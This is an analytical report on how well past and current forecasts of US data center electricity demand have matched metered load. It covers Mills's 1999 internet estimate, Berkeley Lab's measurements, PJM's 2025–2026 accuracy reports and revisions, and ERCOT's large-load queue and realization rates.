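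Jonathan Koomey, then at Berkeley Lab, and colleagues had already replaced Mills's assumptions with measured values in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999). This cut the estimate for the internet by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. A broader estimate, covering all office, telecommunications and network equipment and the power used to manufacture it, was about 3%. Koomey also noted that growth in national electricity sales had slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year after that, when internet use was rising fastest. A new load as large as the one Mills described would have sped growth up.

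Mills did the study for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry group, and used it to argue before Congress against limits on emissions. The press still repeated the numbers for years, and they became part of the explanation for California's power crisis in 2001. A decade after the Forbes article, data centers used about 1.5% of US electricity. Personal computers used more, but total national demand had hardly grown for several years, so computing could not have come close to using half the country's electricity. A later study, *Growth in Data Center Electricity use 2005 to 2010*, dismisses the 1999 claims as "erroneous in every important respect".

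### What data centers asked for and what they drew

The scare had some basis in the very large requests that developers were filing. Berkeley Lab's *Data center energy use* (2002) reports that utilities in California, New York and Washington state received applications for tens to hundreds of megawatts each. One group of developers told Sacramento's utility that it would need 50 to 60 MW, about as much as all other growth in the area in a normal year. The utilities had little to check these figures against, according to *Data Center Energy Research and Deployment Roadmap*, a later plan for research in California.

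Berkeley Lab then got access to a data center in Silicon Valley, on condition that it mask confidential data. For *Data center power requirements* (2003), Mitchell-Jackson, Koomey and colleagues read the power meters in January 2001, counted the equipment and checked their total against the electricity bill. The owner had designed the computer rooms for 646 watts of computing equipment per square meter, but the equipment drew 169, about a quarter. Tenants had leased all of the space, but on average they used only a third of the rack capacity, and nearly half the racks in the area that the researchers inspected were empty.

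Estimates from outside the building were worse. Multiplying the whole floor area by the often-quoted 1,100 watts per square meter gives 12.5 MW, about 14 times the 0.9 MW that the data center used. Bills from four other sites gave densities close to the measured one. Applying the measured density to all the hosting data centers in the country put their total below 500 MW in 2000, less than the sum of ten 50 MW requests.

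Fraser (2001), a consultant who represented data center developers, explained their side of the power requests in *Another Energy "Beast" Emerges!* Large tenants insisted on space that could support 100 watts per square foot, although existing sites averaged less than 50. A utility needed 12 to 18 months to add 10 MW, while a data center could open in about six months. Developers asked for the full amount at the start because those who requested a small first phase might run out of power and lose tenants. Utilities wanted to see a bill from a site that used 100 watts per square foot, but no developer could show them one. Some utilities began to demand minimum payments or multimillion-dollar deposits, and worried that the start-ups signing these contracts would fail, as many were doing.

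Apart from the size of the numbers, most of this could describe 2025. Mitchell-Jackson and colleagues listed the habit of taking one project to several utilities among their ten reasons for inflated forecasts, two decades before duplicate requests became a national issue.

### The 2007 projection and the flat decade

Data center electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported to Congress that data centers had used about 61 TWh in 2006 and would use about 100 TWh in 2011 if current trends continued. The US Department of Energy later estimated that a 10% saving in 2011 would be 10.7 TWh, which implies a total of 107 TWh. Reaching that total would take growth of about 12% a year from 2006, compared with about 15% a year between 2000 and 2005.

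The projected growth didn't happen. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, after minimal growth since about 2010. The projection for 2011 was therefore around three quarters too high. Companies were running far more computing on the same amount of electricity because they moved servers from their own offices into cloud facilities, kept the servers busier, cooled them with less power, and bought machines that used less when idle. The agency's report had also estimated that the best available technology could improve efficiency by as much as 70%, but the projection that failed assumed current trends would continue.

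The flat period then ended too. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, put use in 2025 at more than 200 TWh.

| Year | US data center use | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 61 TWh | 1.5% |
| 2014 to 2016 | about 60 TWh a year | about 1.5% |
| 2018 | 76 TWh | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |
| 2025 | more than 200 TWh | 4.8% |

These are modeled estimates made with different methods, so the growth between any two rows is approximate. Shehabi and colleagues based theirs on shipments of servers and the power each type draws, because nobody meters the whole sector. They date the change to 2017, when servers with AI chips were numerous enough to affect the total. Projecting the flat trend of 2014 to 2016 forward to 2023 would have given 60 TWh, about a third of the estimate for that year.

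Many people expected flat demand to last. In 2017, RMI described US load growth as "structurally flat" and warned that utilities might never need the plants they were building. Forecasts had been too high for a decade, which supported this view. As late as January 2021, utilities' resource plans showed only 7% growth from 2023 to 2035. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, national electricity use rose by more than 4% between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 2026, more than in the previous 15 years combined.

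Koomey, who had been right in 2000, was also cautious early in the AI boom. In a February 2025 report funded by the chipmaker Nvidia, Das and colleagues found no evidence of rapid growth in national demand, using data that ended in 2023. To show that data centers would be only one of several sources of growth, they used EPRI's highest projection as an extreme case, with data centers using about 8% of US electricity in 2030. EPRI's 2026 range starts at 9%, so within about a year and a half the extreme case was below EPRI's lowest projection, though the new range is also a forecast and may be too high.

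### How the misses happened

In each of these periods, forecasters expected the recent past to continue. They expected more growth after the 1960s, the economic expansion of the early 2000s and the first data center boom, and little growth after the flat 2010s. Most of the inaccurate forecasts were too high because demand slowed down more often than it sped up, but the forecasts at the start of the AI boom were too low.

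Extending a trend works well until the trend breaks. National demand has had about three large breaks in 50 years: in the mid-1970s, around 2007, and around 2022. If breaks come at random about once every 17 years, the chance that a forecast for n years ahead contains at least one is

1 − e^(−n/17)

The chance of a break is about 25% for a five-year forecast and 45% for a ten-year one. Three breaks are too few for a precise rate, but they show why forecasts for 2035 deserve much less trust than forecasts for 2030. A forecast would be most useful to someone estimating the growth of AI during a break, but utilities have recognized each break late.

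Efficiency was a separate cause of error in the 1970s, the 2000s and 2007. Forecasters found it hard to predict because it came from many small decisions, such as replacing a refrigerator or consolidating servers. Sward and colleagues note that many utilities forecast from past use per customer, which had been falling for decades. New loads are easier to count than efficiency gains because customers have to apply for new loads but not for reductions in use.

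It was mainly with data centers that forecasters confused the power customers requested with the power they used, although the western utilities made a similar mistake with factories. The mistake inflates a forecast even if the estimate of the industry's growth is right.

### Whether the record applies to AI

The case for applying these precedents to AI is that developers still request power before they have tenants, and data centers still take less time to build than the lines and substations that serve them. Das and colleagues argue that efficiency could also follow the old pattern. During the doubling from 2000 to 2005, companies bought whatever equipment they could get, then started saving power once costs and shortages began to constrain them. AI companies had begun to save power too. Software still has plenty of room for savings. The report cites a matrix multiplication that better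 programming and hardware could speed up by a factor of 60,000.

Das and colleagues added a note about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose January 2025 model reportedly cost far less to develop than rival models, as an example of savings that could lower demand below expectations. That was a reasonable concern, but the largest technology companies roughly doubled their spending over the following year. As Das and colleagues also observe, AI developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models.

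Some of the savings that kept demand flat in the 2010s are also no longer available. In the Silicon Valley data center of 2001, the computer rooms needed 907 kW, 2.1 times the 432 kW that the computers drew. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses took the rest. Charles River Associates assumes a factor of 1.1 for new AI data centers, so eliminating all the overhead there would save only about 9%. Moving servers from half-empty office rooms to the cloud also saved electricity, but AI servers are in large, busy facilities from the start.

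The remaining savings would have to come from chips and software. According to Das and colleagues, the computing that a chip can do with a given amount of energy doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and has doubled every 2.6 years since, a current gain of about 31% a year. If chips were the only source of savings, power use would stay flat only if AI compute grew no faster than that. The compute used to train notable AI models has been growing more than fourfold a year. Better software reduces the compute needed for a given task, but to keep power use flat, as it was in the 2010s, it would have to do so very quickly and without leading companies to attempt larger tasks.

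Higher electricity prices are also less likely to reduce demand than they were in the 1970s, when households surprised utilities by cutting back. A 1 GW campus with a load factor of 82% uses about 7.2 TWh a year. At $30 per megawatt-hour, the average wholesale price that Crosier and colleagues use for Texas, the energy costs about $215 million. Doubling the price would add $215 million a year to a campus that costs some $50 billion to build and equip. A company that has already bought the chips would have little reason to switch them off. A fall in AI revenue would be a much bigger threat to demand, and is closer to what ended the data center boom of 2000.

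The internet scare is a poor precedent in one respect. Mills overestimated how much electricity the internet was using at the time by a factor of eight. People who doubt today's forecasts mostly accept that data centers already use 4% to 5% of US electricity, and they disagree about how much data centers will use in 2030.

Sward and colleagues describe the recent forecasts as the NERC fan turned upside down, because utilities have raised them every year instead of lowering them. If planners are as slow to accept a change as they were after 1973, their current forecasts should still be too low. That argument was stronger at the end of 2025, when five-year forecasts had risen three times in a row. PJM then lowered its near-term forecast in January 2026, and utilities in its region cut their large-load figures that autumn. Cuts after several increases suggest that planners are no longer simply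 catching up, although one year of cuts in one region is not much evidence.

The average errors in resource plans come mostly from forecasts of ordinary customers in a weak economy, so an AI forecaster shouldn't subtract 8% or 17% from a forecast of mostly data center load. The gap between design and use in 2001 is more relevant, but today's gap is probably smaller. The Silicon Valley data center rented floor space to many small tenants who filled it slowly. An AI campus usually has one large customer, and most of its cost is in the chips, so leaving racks empty is very expensive. PJM assumes that data centers draw 70% of what they request, which implies a much smaller gap than Berkeley Lab found.

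## How recent grid operator forecasts compare with metered demand

Most of the growth in forecasts made since 2022 comes from data centers, which planners had never before had to forecast on this scale. Few of these forecasts have reached the dates they cover. In the best test so far, PJM compared its forecast of data center load for July 2025 with the load its utilities measured, and the forecast was too low.

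### PJM's data centers in July 2025

In its May 2026 accuracy report, PJM (2026) compared the large load adjustments in its January 2025 forecast with the utilities' readings for July 2025.

| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Measured (MW) | Measured against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| AEP (Ohio and neighboring states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
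| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| PPL, ATSI, Baltimore and Allegheny | 169 | not published | |
| Total | 7,735 | 8,167 | +6% |

The forecast was 7,735 MW and the measured load was 8,167 MW. These are easy to reverse, but other parts of the report settle which is which. PJM has no measured history for the PPL, ATSI and Allegheny zones, and it withholds Baltimore's because the load belongs to a single customer, so the numbers that include those four zones must be the forecast. PJM also charts each zone's share of the measured load, and those shares, including 68.1% for Dominion and 21.1% for AEP, match the 8,167 MW total.

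The 6% is probably an underestimate. Any data centers in the four unmeasured zones would add to the measured total. Without those zones, measured demand was 8,167 MW against a forecast of 7,566 MW, or 8% higher. One of the cooperatives inside the Dominion zone also has no measured history. The forecast itself may be too high for this comparison, because according to Boyd the older forecasts may include large loads other than data centers.

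As with the older resource plans, the percentage error was larger for growth than for the level of demand. PJM's report plots earlier months without giving their totals, so the starting figures here are hypothetical. If demand in the four measured zones had been 6,500 MW in July 2024, PJM would have forecast growth of 1,066 MW, and actual growth would have been 1,667 MW, or 56% more. If demand had started at 5,500 MW, actual growth would have been 29% above forecast.

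This result counts against the view that load forecasts are inflated, but only over a short horizon. PJM published the forecast in January 2025, six months before the July load it was tested against. A data center takes a year or two to build, so nearly all of that load came from buildings that already existed or were close to opening in January. Duplicate requests could hardly affect the load, because they never draw power. PJM was in effect forecasting how quickly tenants would fill buildings that utilities already knew about, and tenants filled them faster than it expected. Critics mainly complain about projects due in 2028 or 2030, most of which didn't exist in July 2025.

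### What the readings leave out

A few days after the report appeared, Sussler (2026) wrote to PJM on behalf of the Maryland Office of People's Counsel in *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*. He welcomed the report and asked, among other things, whether PJM had adjusted the measured loads for weather. PJM's forecasts assume median weather, and data centers use more power for cooling when it is hot, so a hot July would push the readings above the forecast even if the number of servers was as expected. Heat could explain some of the 8%, but probably not all of it, because cooling and other overhead add little to the load of a new AI data center, though they add more to that of an older one.

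Sussler also asked whether all utilities meter the same way, and whether the readings came from the hour of PJM's regional peak. If each zone reported its own highest hour, and those hours differed, the sum would exceed the data centers' highest combined load. The difference should be small for customers that run day and night.

He also asked how each site's load compared with the capacity its owner had committed to. PJM's report gives neither this comparison nor the number of sites behind each figure. A zone could match its forecast because every site grew as planned, or because one site grew twice as fast while another was cancelled. The difference matters for a 2030 forecast, because the second case would suggest that the utility had been lucky.

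The zones in the test will also make up a smaller share of large load. PJM expects Dominion's share to fall from 68% in 2025 to 36% in 2030. It expects PPL, which has no measured history, to go from zero to 13%. According to Power Magazine, data centers contributed to the adjustments in 14 zones in the 2026 forecast, but PJM has published measurements for only four. Those four make up about three quarters of the large load expected in 2030. Dominion has been connecting data centers for longer than any other utility, so its record may be a poor guide to how well a utility forecasts its first few data centers.

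### Forecasts from 2022 to 2024

PJM's report also plots the large load adjustments from earlier forecasts against the measured loads, but those adjustments don't all cover the same load. In the New Jersey zone, for example, PJM didn't have hourly data for existing data centers when it made the 2024 forecast, so it published only the load that new data centers would add. PJM had to add an estimate of the existing load to the zone's chart. Comparing the published figure directly with a meter reading would make the forecast look far too low.

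The total peak is less direct evidence about data centers, but PJM has defined it consistently. In January 2023 PJM expected its summer peak to grow by 0.4% a year over the next decade. A year later it expected 1.7%, according to Howland's *PJM Triples Annual Load Growth Forecast to 2.4%* (the 2.4% in the title is for energy, not peak load). *PJM's Summer Search* (2026), by the energy consultancy Energy GPS, lists metered peaks of 147.8 GW in 2022, 152.6 GW in 2024, 160.2 GW in 2025, and 162.2 GW on July 2, 2026.

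Growth of 0.4% a year from 2022 would have brought the peak to about 150 GW in 2026, 12 GW below the metered peak. Growth of 1.7% a year from 2024 would have brought it to about 158 GW, 4 GW below. These comparisons are rough, because growth in any one year can differ from a ten-year average and the weather differed between the years. But the first gap is large, and PJM made the 0.4% forecast after ChatGPT's release, when Dominion's data centers were already growing quickly.

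The later forecasts can be compared directly with actual peaks. PJM (2026), a summer readiness presentation to Pennsylvania's regulator, lists the forecast peaks for 2025 and 2026 and the actual peak for 2025. The actual 2026 peak comes from Baker (2026), *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*.

| Forecast issued | Summer | Time ahead | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Actual above forecast |
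|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2025 | 6 months | 154.0 GW | 161.3 GW | 5% |
| January 2026 | 2026 | 6 months | 156.4 GW | 168.2 GW | 8% |
| January 2025 | 2026 | 18 months | 158.9 GW | 168.2 GW | 6% |

The 168.2 GW figure is higher than the metered 162 GW because it includes about 6 GW of cuts that PJM called for on July 2 from customers it pays to reduce their use in an emergency. PJM forecasts the peak before cuts, so 168.2 GW is the right number to compare with its forecasts. The 168.2 GW peak broke the record of 165.6 GW set in 2006.

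Weather explains most of these gaps. PJM's heat and humidity index reached a record 85 degrees during that week, against an average summer maximum of 76 from 2015 to 2025. PJM's operations staff had studied a high case of 169.1 GW before the summer, so the peak was within the range they had prepared for. In 2025 the total peak was 7.3 GW above forecast, but load at the measured data centers was only about 0.4 to 0.6 GW above its forecast, so the total alone is almost no evidence about data centers.

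A better use of the total is to compare it on days with the same temperature in different years. Energy GPS did this for evening load in PJM, using the temperature in Philadelphia, and found that power use on equally hot afternoons rises each year. It attributes much of the increase to data centers. This method removes most of the effect of weather, but it can't separate data center growth from other growth, such as new factories.

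The July 2026 emergency may also make next year's accuracy report harder to interpret, because the US Department of Energy issued orders that allowed back-up generators to run. If data centers switched to their own generators, the utilities' meters would show less load than the chips and cooling were using. Sussler had asked PJM a month earlier how much back-up generation the large loads have.

### What PJM changed in January 2026

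PJM's January 2026 forecast was the first to use its stricter rules for large loads. For years before 2030, the rules count only projects with firm commitments, and from 2030 on they count most other projects at half their load. *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026) compares the result with the previous year's forecast.

| Year | Change in summer peak | Change in winter peak |
|---|---|---|
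| 2027 | −3.7 GW (−2.3%) | −5.8 GW (−3.9%) |
| 2029 | −4.6 GW (−2.7%) | −7.1 GW (−4.4%) |
| 2031 | −1.6 GW (−0.9%) | −4.7 GW (−2.6%) |
| 2040 (winter: 2039) | +18.6 GW (+7.8%) | +11.5 GW (+5.2%) |

PJM cut its forecast for the summer of 2028, the year its next capacity auction covered, by 4.4 GW, but raised its ten-year growth rate from 3.1% to 3.6% a year. About a third of that increase comes from a lower starting point. PJM lowered the 2026 peak by 1.6%, which raises the ten-year growth rate by about 0.16 percentage points even if the end stays the same. The rest comes from a higher forecast for the mid-2030s.

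Data centers explain only part of the cuts. Large loads accounted for a 0.7% reduction in the summer 2026 forecast, weaker economic projections for 0.5% and electric vehicles for 0.1%, Utility Dive reported. Large loads made up about 1.1 GW of the 2.6 GW total, so news stories that attributed the whole reduction to a weaker AI boom overstated its effect by a factor of about two.

PJM's rules, rather than its judgment about data centers, may account for some of the remaining reduction. Suppose a utility reports a 1,000 MW site that will open in mid-2027 and be full a year later. PJM's rules count 700 MW, reached over at least 36 months. If the load rises evenly over 36 months, PJM's forecast includes 233 MW in mid-2028, compared with the utility's 1,000 MW, and 700 MW in mid-2030. The reduction is 77% after one year and 30% after three. Because the rules reduce the near-term years most, a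 forecast made under them will look as if projects are running late even if they are on schedule. Modo Energy, an analytics firm, notes that the minimum ramp applies to projects of every size.

The gap between the old and new forecasts shrinks from 4.6 GW in 2029 to 1.6 GW in 2031. At least some of that recovery must come from PJM starting to count unsigned projects in 2030, so it isn't evidence that companies plan to speed up construction that year.

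Analysts at Jefferies attributed the lower numbers to delays rather than weaker demand. The size of the cut fits that reading. The reduction for 2028 was 4.4 GW, and the old forecast was rising by 5 or 6 GW a year around then, so the cut is equivalent to pushing the old forecast back by about nine months. But we can't tell from the revision whether delays are the right explanation, because a planner with less confidence in the unsigned projects would have produced much the same near-term figures, and the higher figures for 2040 depend partly on the consultants' national projections that PJM used.

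The regional total also hides some large changes in individual zones. For 2031, PJM cut its forecast for the AEP zone by 3.7 GW and raised Commonwealth Edison's by the same amount. It raised Dayton's by 27% and cut the forecast for ATSI, in Ohio and Pennsylvania, by 8%. Dayton's forecast ten-year growth rate rose from 1.2% to 5.2% a year in a single revision. Zone forecasts that change this much from year to year can't be very informative about any one place, though the total may be steadier if some of the changes come from the same projects moving between utilities.

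PJM tightened its near-term rules in the same forecast cycle in which utilities submitted the July 2025 readings, even though those readings were higher than PJM had expected. The new rules could still be right, since the old forecast might have been too low for buildings that were already open and too high for buildings that were not. But the data PJM had gave it no reason to think its forecast for the next few months was too high. This mismatch seems the strongest argument for the Maryland office's request that PJM build measured experience into the forecast, including how quickly past projects ramped up and how many were cancelled.

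### The figures for 2027

PJM planned to share the large load adjustments for its January 2027 forecast in November, PJM Inside Lines reported. The public evidence so far comes from utilities and mostly suggests lower forecasts. Exelon, which owns Commonwealth Edison and several other utilities in PJM, cut its figures in the summer, before the wider reductions in the fall. The data center load it rates as "high probability" fell 40% to 11 GW (Howland, 2026, *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*), so it must have been about 18 GW before. Exelon's chief financial officer, Jeanne Jones, attributed the drop to agreements that let the company weed out speculative projects.

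The Exelon figure matters because Commonwealth Edison had one of the largest increases in PJM's January 2026 forecast. If the 2027 forecast reverses part of that increase, the zone's forecast will have risen by several gigawatts and then fallen within a year, with no change in the number of data centers drawing power there. Still, 11 GW is a better number than 18 GW because it is what remains after customers had to sign something. The January 2027 forecast will probably show lower near-term totals, but that wouldn't be evidence of weaker AI demand, because stricter paperwork would lower them even in a year when demand was strong.

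### Texas, the United States and Ireland

ERCOT raised its forecast of the 2030 peak in Texas by almost 50 GW between its 2023 and 2025 filings. Actual demand stayed below the August 2023 record of 85.5 GW in the summers of 2024 and 2025. To reach the 139 GW that the 2025 filing forecasts for 2030, the peak would have to grow by more than 10 GW a year from 2025.

The flat peak is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, partly because mild weather held demand down, particularly in 2025. Large customers in Texas also have a strong reason to cut their use in the hottest hours, as cryptocurrency miners routinely do, because their share of transmission costs depends on how much they draw at the summer peaks. A new data center can therefore add a lot to the state's annual electricity use but little to its peak, and Texas did use more electricity in those years. Still, by the end of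 summer 2025, there was no support in metered demand for using that year's filing as a guide to how many data centers were about to appear.

National figures suggest that the earliest forecasts in the boom were too low. The 2022 forecasts underestimated growth in the national peak over three years by more than a quarter. They predicted that the peak would grow by 2.6% over five years. National electricity use has already risen by more than 4%, and if the Energy Information Administration is right, it will have risen by at least 6% by the end of 2027. A 6% increase would be more than twice the growth planners expected in the peak.

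The comparison is rough because data centers add more to energy use than to peak demand. The 2023 filings, which forecast growth of 4.7% over five years, were closer to metered demand. Whether they were also too low depends on demand in 2027 and 2028.

Walton reported that the federal agency expects sales to commercial customers, the category that includes most data centers, to grow by 3.3% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027, and to account for most of the growth in national electricity use. That growth is modest next to a forecast of 166 GW by 2030. The federal figures are also forecasts, and the agency's model does not include private information about which campuses will open.

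Ireland's Central Statistics Office uses meter readings to publish the annual electricity use of data centers, data that American analysts lack. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. Their consumption grew by 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

The grid operator had largely stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin, so the remaining growth in metered load came from existing sites filling up. The slowdown is not evidence that Irish demand for computing was fading. A utility's forecast of connections would have predicted load in those years fairly well, while a forecast based on demand for computing would have been much too high. Where the grid limits load, anyone forecasting AI compute has to check whether the chips went to another country.

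### When the 2030 forecasts come due

PJM expects data center load in its region to grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. Boyd says PJM will publish an accuracy report every May. The first covered the previous July, so if PJM keeps to that pattern, the report that tests the 2030 figure will appear in May 2031.

An AI forecaster doesn't have to wait that long. Adding 30 GW by July 2030 to the 8.2 GW measured in July 2025 would require growth of 36% a year at a constant rate, or 6 GW a year if the same amount is added each year. These two paths give a range for each year in between.

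| Measured in | Published in | Constant growth rate | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | May 2027 | 11 GW | 14 GW |
| July 2027 | May 2028 | 15 GW | 20 GW |
| July 2028 | May 2029 | 21 GW | 26 GW |
| July 2029 | May 2030 | 28 GW | 32 GW |
| July 2030 | May 2031 | 38 GW | 38 GW |

A measured load well below 15 GW for July 2027 would make 30 GW of growth by 2030 very unlikely. The July 2026 measurement is less decisive, because it covers a single year and the emergency may have distorted it, but anything under 10 GW would be a warning. The utilities' unscreened requests called for 32 GW of new load by 2028, which can be checked in May 2029. For those requests to be accurate, measured load would have to reach about 40 GW two years earlier than PJM's own figure implies.

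PJM's ramp rule allows an even earlier check. If a data center takes three years to reach its full draw, a site must start taking power by July 2027 to be full in July 2030. Suppose utilities connect the same amount of capacity each July from 2026 to 2029, and each group of sites ramps up evenly. By July 2030 the first two groups are full, the third is two thirds full and the fourth is one third full, so their combined load equals that of three full groups. To reach 30 GW, each group would have to draw 10 GW when full, which is about 14 GW of requested capacity a year at PJM's assumed 70% use. Sites that opened before 2026 and are still ramping up would lower the requirement somewhat.

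Utilities know how much data center capacity they connected in the year to July 2026, and by the summer of 2027 they will know the figure for the following year. If that second figure is closer to 3 GW than to 10 GW, PJM's 2030 forecast will look too high, unless new data centers increase their power use much faster than PJM assumes. The July 2025 readings suggest that they might.

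## How much requested load gets built

Many of the data centers in forecasts for 2030 don't exist yet, so the forecasts depend on an assumed realization rate, the share of requested or contracted megawatts that a site ends up drawing. Measuring that rate requires following individual projects from the first request to metered use. The total size of a queue of requests can't be used to measure it, because the total can stay the same while half of the projects drop out and new ones replace them. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has one of the fastest-growing queues and has checked what happened to some of its older projects.

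### The Texas queue

ERCOT's queue of large loads (customers of 75 MW or more in Texas) grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By March 26, 2026, it had reached about 410 GW. That was 178 GW more than at the end of 2025, and ERCOT received 198 new requests in the first quarter, according to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). It had received 225 in all of 2025. If the whole 178 GW increase came from the 198 new requests, they averaged about 900 MW each. By August 3 the queue was at about 474 GW, and roughly 90% of it was data centers.

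The Texas Tribune reported that a company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, and that ERCOT had designed its process for 40 to 50 projects. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the number of gigawatts at each stage, taken from ERCOT's April 2026 report.

| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
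| Studies under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to take power, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | |

The 1.3% is not a realization rate, because two fifths of the queue had arrived since the start of the year, too recently for those data centers to be running by April. The queue at the end of 2024 is a better starting point. It totaled 63 GW, and the 9.1 GW of operating and approved sites equals 14% of that, so at most 14% of that queue had been approved or started operating after 16 months. That is still a poor guide to the final share, because many of the other projects had asked for later dates. The operating figure is also the sum of the highest draw each site has ever recorded (ERCOT 2026), so the sites have probably never drawn 5.9 GW at the same moment.

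The queue feeds into the official forecast through the utilities. In April 2026 ERCOT's preliminary forecast showed peak demand of 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, over 250 GW of it from large loads. The record peak was 85.5 GW. ERCOT said when it published the forecast that it was "not a prediction of what will be built". A year earlier the utilities' figure for 2029 had been 197 GW. Someone forecasting AI compute who took these numbers at face value would have concluded that expected 2029 demand in Texas had grown by 81 GW in twelve months.

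### What happened to the older projects

The forecasts are this high partly because a 2023 state law, House Bill 5066, made planners consider load that has no signed agreement. Under the rules that followed, a utility can support a project with a letter from one of its officers attesting that the load is coming. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, the number of contracted projects for 2030 rose from 64 to 132, and the number supported only by officers' letters rose from 92 to 281. Expected data center growth by 2030 rose from 29.6 to 78 GW.

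ERCOT's managers responded by comparing past requests with what actually happened. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025), presented to the board in April 2025, reports three results and an adjustment based on each.

| Projects | Result | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| All large loads due in 2022 to 2024 | Started about 220 days late on average | Delay every new large load by 180 days |
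| Data centers due in 2022 to 2024 | Drew 49.8% of the requested load | Count 49.8% of the request |
| Loads with officers' letters due in 2024 | 55.4% of the load was in service by February 2025 | Count 55.4% of the request |

The last two adjustments are multiplied together, so a 100 MW data center with only an officer's letter counts as 27.6 MW, and one with a contract counts as 49.8 MW. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that, across all types of large load, the adjusted forecast for 2030 contained 37% of what customers had requested.

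This is some of the best public evidence on realization, but the three results overlap. ERCOT counted the officer-letter projects in February 2025, when some of them were only two months past their due dates. If projects are typically 220 days late, many would be missing from that count even if developers eventually built every one. Suppose delays vary randomly around that average (an exponential distribution), so that the share of projects in service t days after the due date is

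1 − e^(−t/220)

If projects were due evenly through 2024 and counted in mid-February 2025, ordinary lateness alone would bring the average to about 60% of requested load. ERCOT found 55.4%, so lateness could explain nearly all of the shortfall. A forecast that applies both the 180-day delay and the 55.4% figure therefore probably counts the same lateness twice.

The 49.8% has a similar problem, because data centers take several years to fill and sites due in 2022 to 2024 were at most about three years old when ERCOT measured them. RMI writes that data centers "ultimately" reached about half of their requested load, but ERCOT's figures don't establish how much load those sites will eventually use. If some were still adding servers, 49.8% is too low for a site that will have been open for four years by 2030.

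The 220-day average could also understate the delay by a good deal. A project that never starts has no start date, so the average leaves out the worst cases unless ERCOT counted the days that unfinished projects had been overdue.

ERCOT treated the factors as provisional. Under the 2023 law, it needed permission from state regulators to plan transmission on the lower forecast, and it argued for this in a June 4, 2025 filing, as S&P Global reported. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) dropped the delay, counted contracts in full, and applied the discounts only to projects with officers' letters. It forecast a 2031 peak of 150 to 156 GW, compared with 218 GW from the utilities.

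### Whether older sites predict AI campuses

The data centers in the back-test mostly asked for power before the AI boom. ERCOT's chief executive told a state senate committee in April 2026 that after an early wave of requests, only a few came in each quarter until a rush of AI data centers asked for firm service, meaning power that the grid won't interrupt (see the chart in Vegas (2026), *ERCOT Update*). In the fall of 2025, when the queue had just passed 200 GW, 80 of its projects were for more than 1 GW each, according to *Large Load Update*, a summary by Henry, the chief engineer of the reliability organization Texas RE. Most were aiming to start by the middle of 2028.

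The 49.8% may reflect both whether developers build a site and how much of its requested load a finished site uses. A finished AI campus probably uses a larger share of its request than the older sites do, because idle chips cost its owner far more than empty racks cost a landlord. PJM's planning assumption of 70% is a reasonable starting point for such a campus, though even a full one will draw less than its request if the developer allowed for extra cooling on the hottest day.

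AI campuses will probably get a smaller share of their requested load built on time than older projects did. A 1 GW site needs more new lines, substations and power plants than a 100 MW site, so more things can delay it. It is also easier to request a gigawatt than to finance one. The older projects came from a much smaller queue, and those due in 2024 had at least a contract or an officer's letter. In April 2026, almost three quarters of the queue had not submitted studies.

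ERCOT's 49.8% figure is likely too low for a campus under construction and far too high for one that has only been requested. Applying it to both makes the forecast depend on the mix of projects in the queue, which has changed completely since ERCOT made the measurement.

A better test should be available fairly soon. In August 2026, ERCOT (2026) told the state's utility commission that 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency sites had finished every ERCOT step except the final approval to take power. They would reach a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW over five years. ERCOT expected another six loads totaling about 1,959 MW in the first quarter of 2027, and 17 more totaling about 6,874 MW could follow in the second. These 40 projects total 15.4 GW, over two and a half times what was operating in April. Most of them asked for power during the AI boom, they average almost 390 MW, and they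 are near the end of the process. Tracking them to their peak draw will therefore provide much more evidence about AI campuses than the 2022 to 2024 sites can.

### Batch Zero

Until 2026 ERCOT studied requests one at a time. If two projects were close enough to affect the same lines, a change to one could invalidate the study for the other, and ERCOT would have to redo it. Vegas warned that these repeated studies could extend projects by years. Under the new system, ERCOT collects requests into a batch, studies them together, and divides up the capacity the grid can supply. A project keeps its allocation when later requests arrive. ERCOT is the first grid operator in the country to do this for large customers, according to ERCOT (2026). The first batch is called Batch Zero, and ERCOT plans to start the next in about June 2027.

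ERCOT sorts the projects into three groups. "Base load" here means projects far enough along for the study to treat them as given, though elsewhere in the industry the term means steady demand. "Studied load" gets whatever power the grid has room for, possibly later than the developer asked. Everything else waits for a later batch. One site can fall into two groups. At Pecos, in west Texas, the data center company Core Scientific got conditional base-load status for the 300 MW it already has and studied-load status for another 300 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*. The company won't know how much power it gets, or when, until the study is finished.

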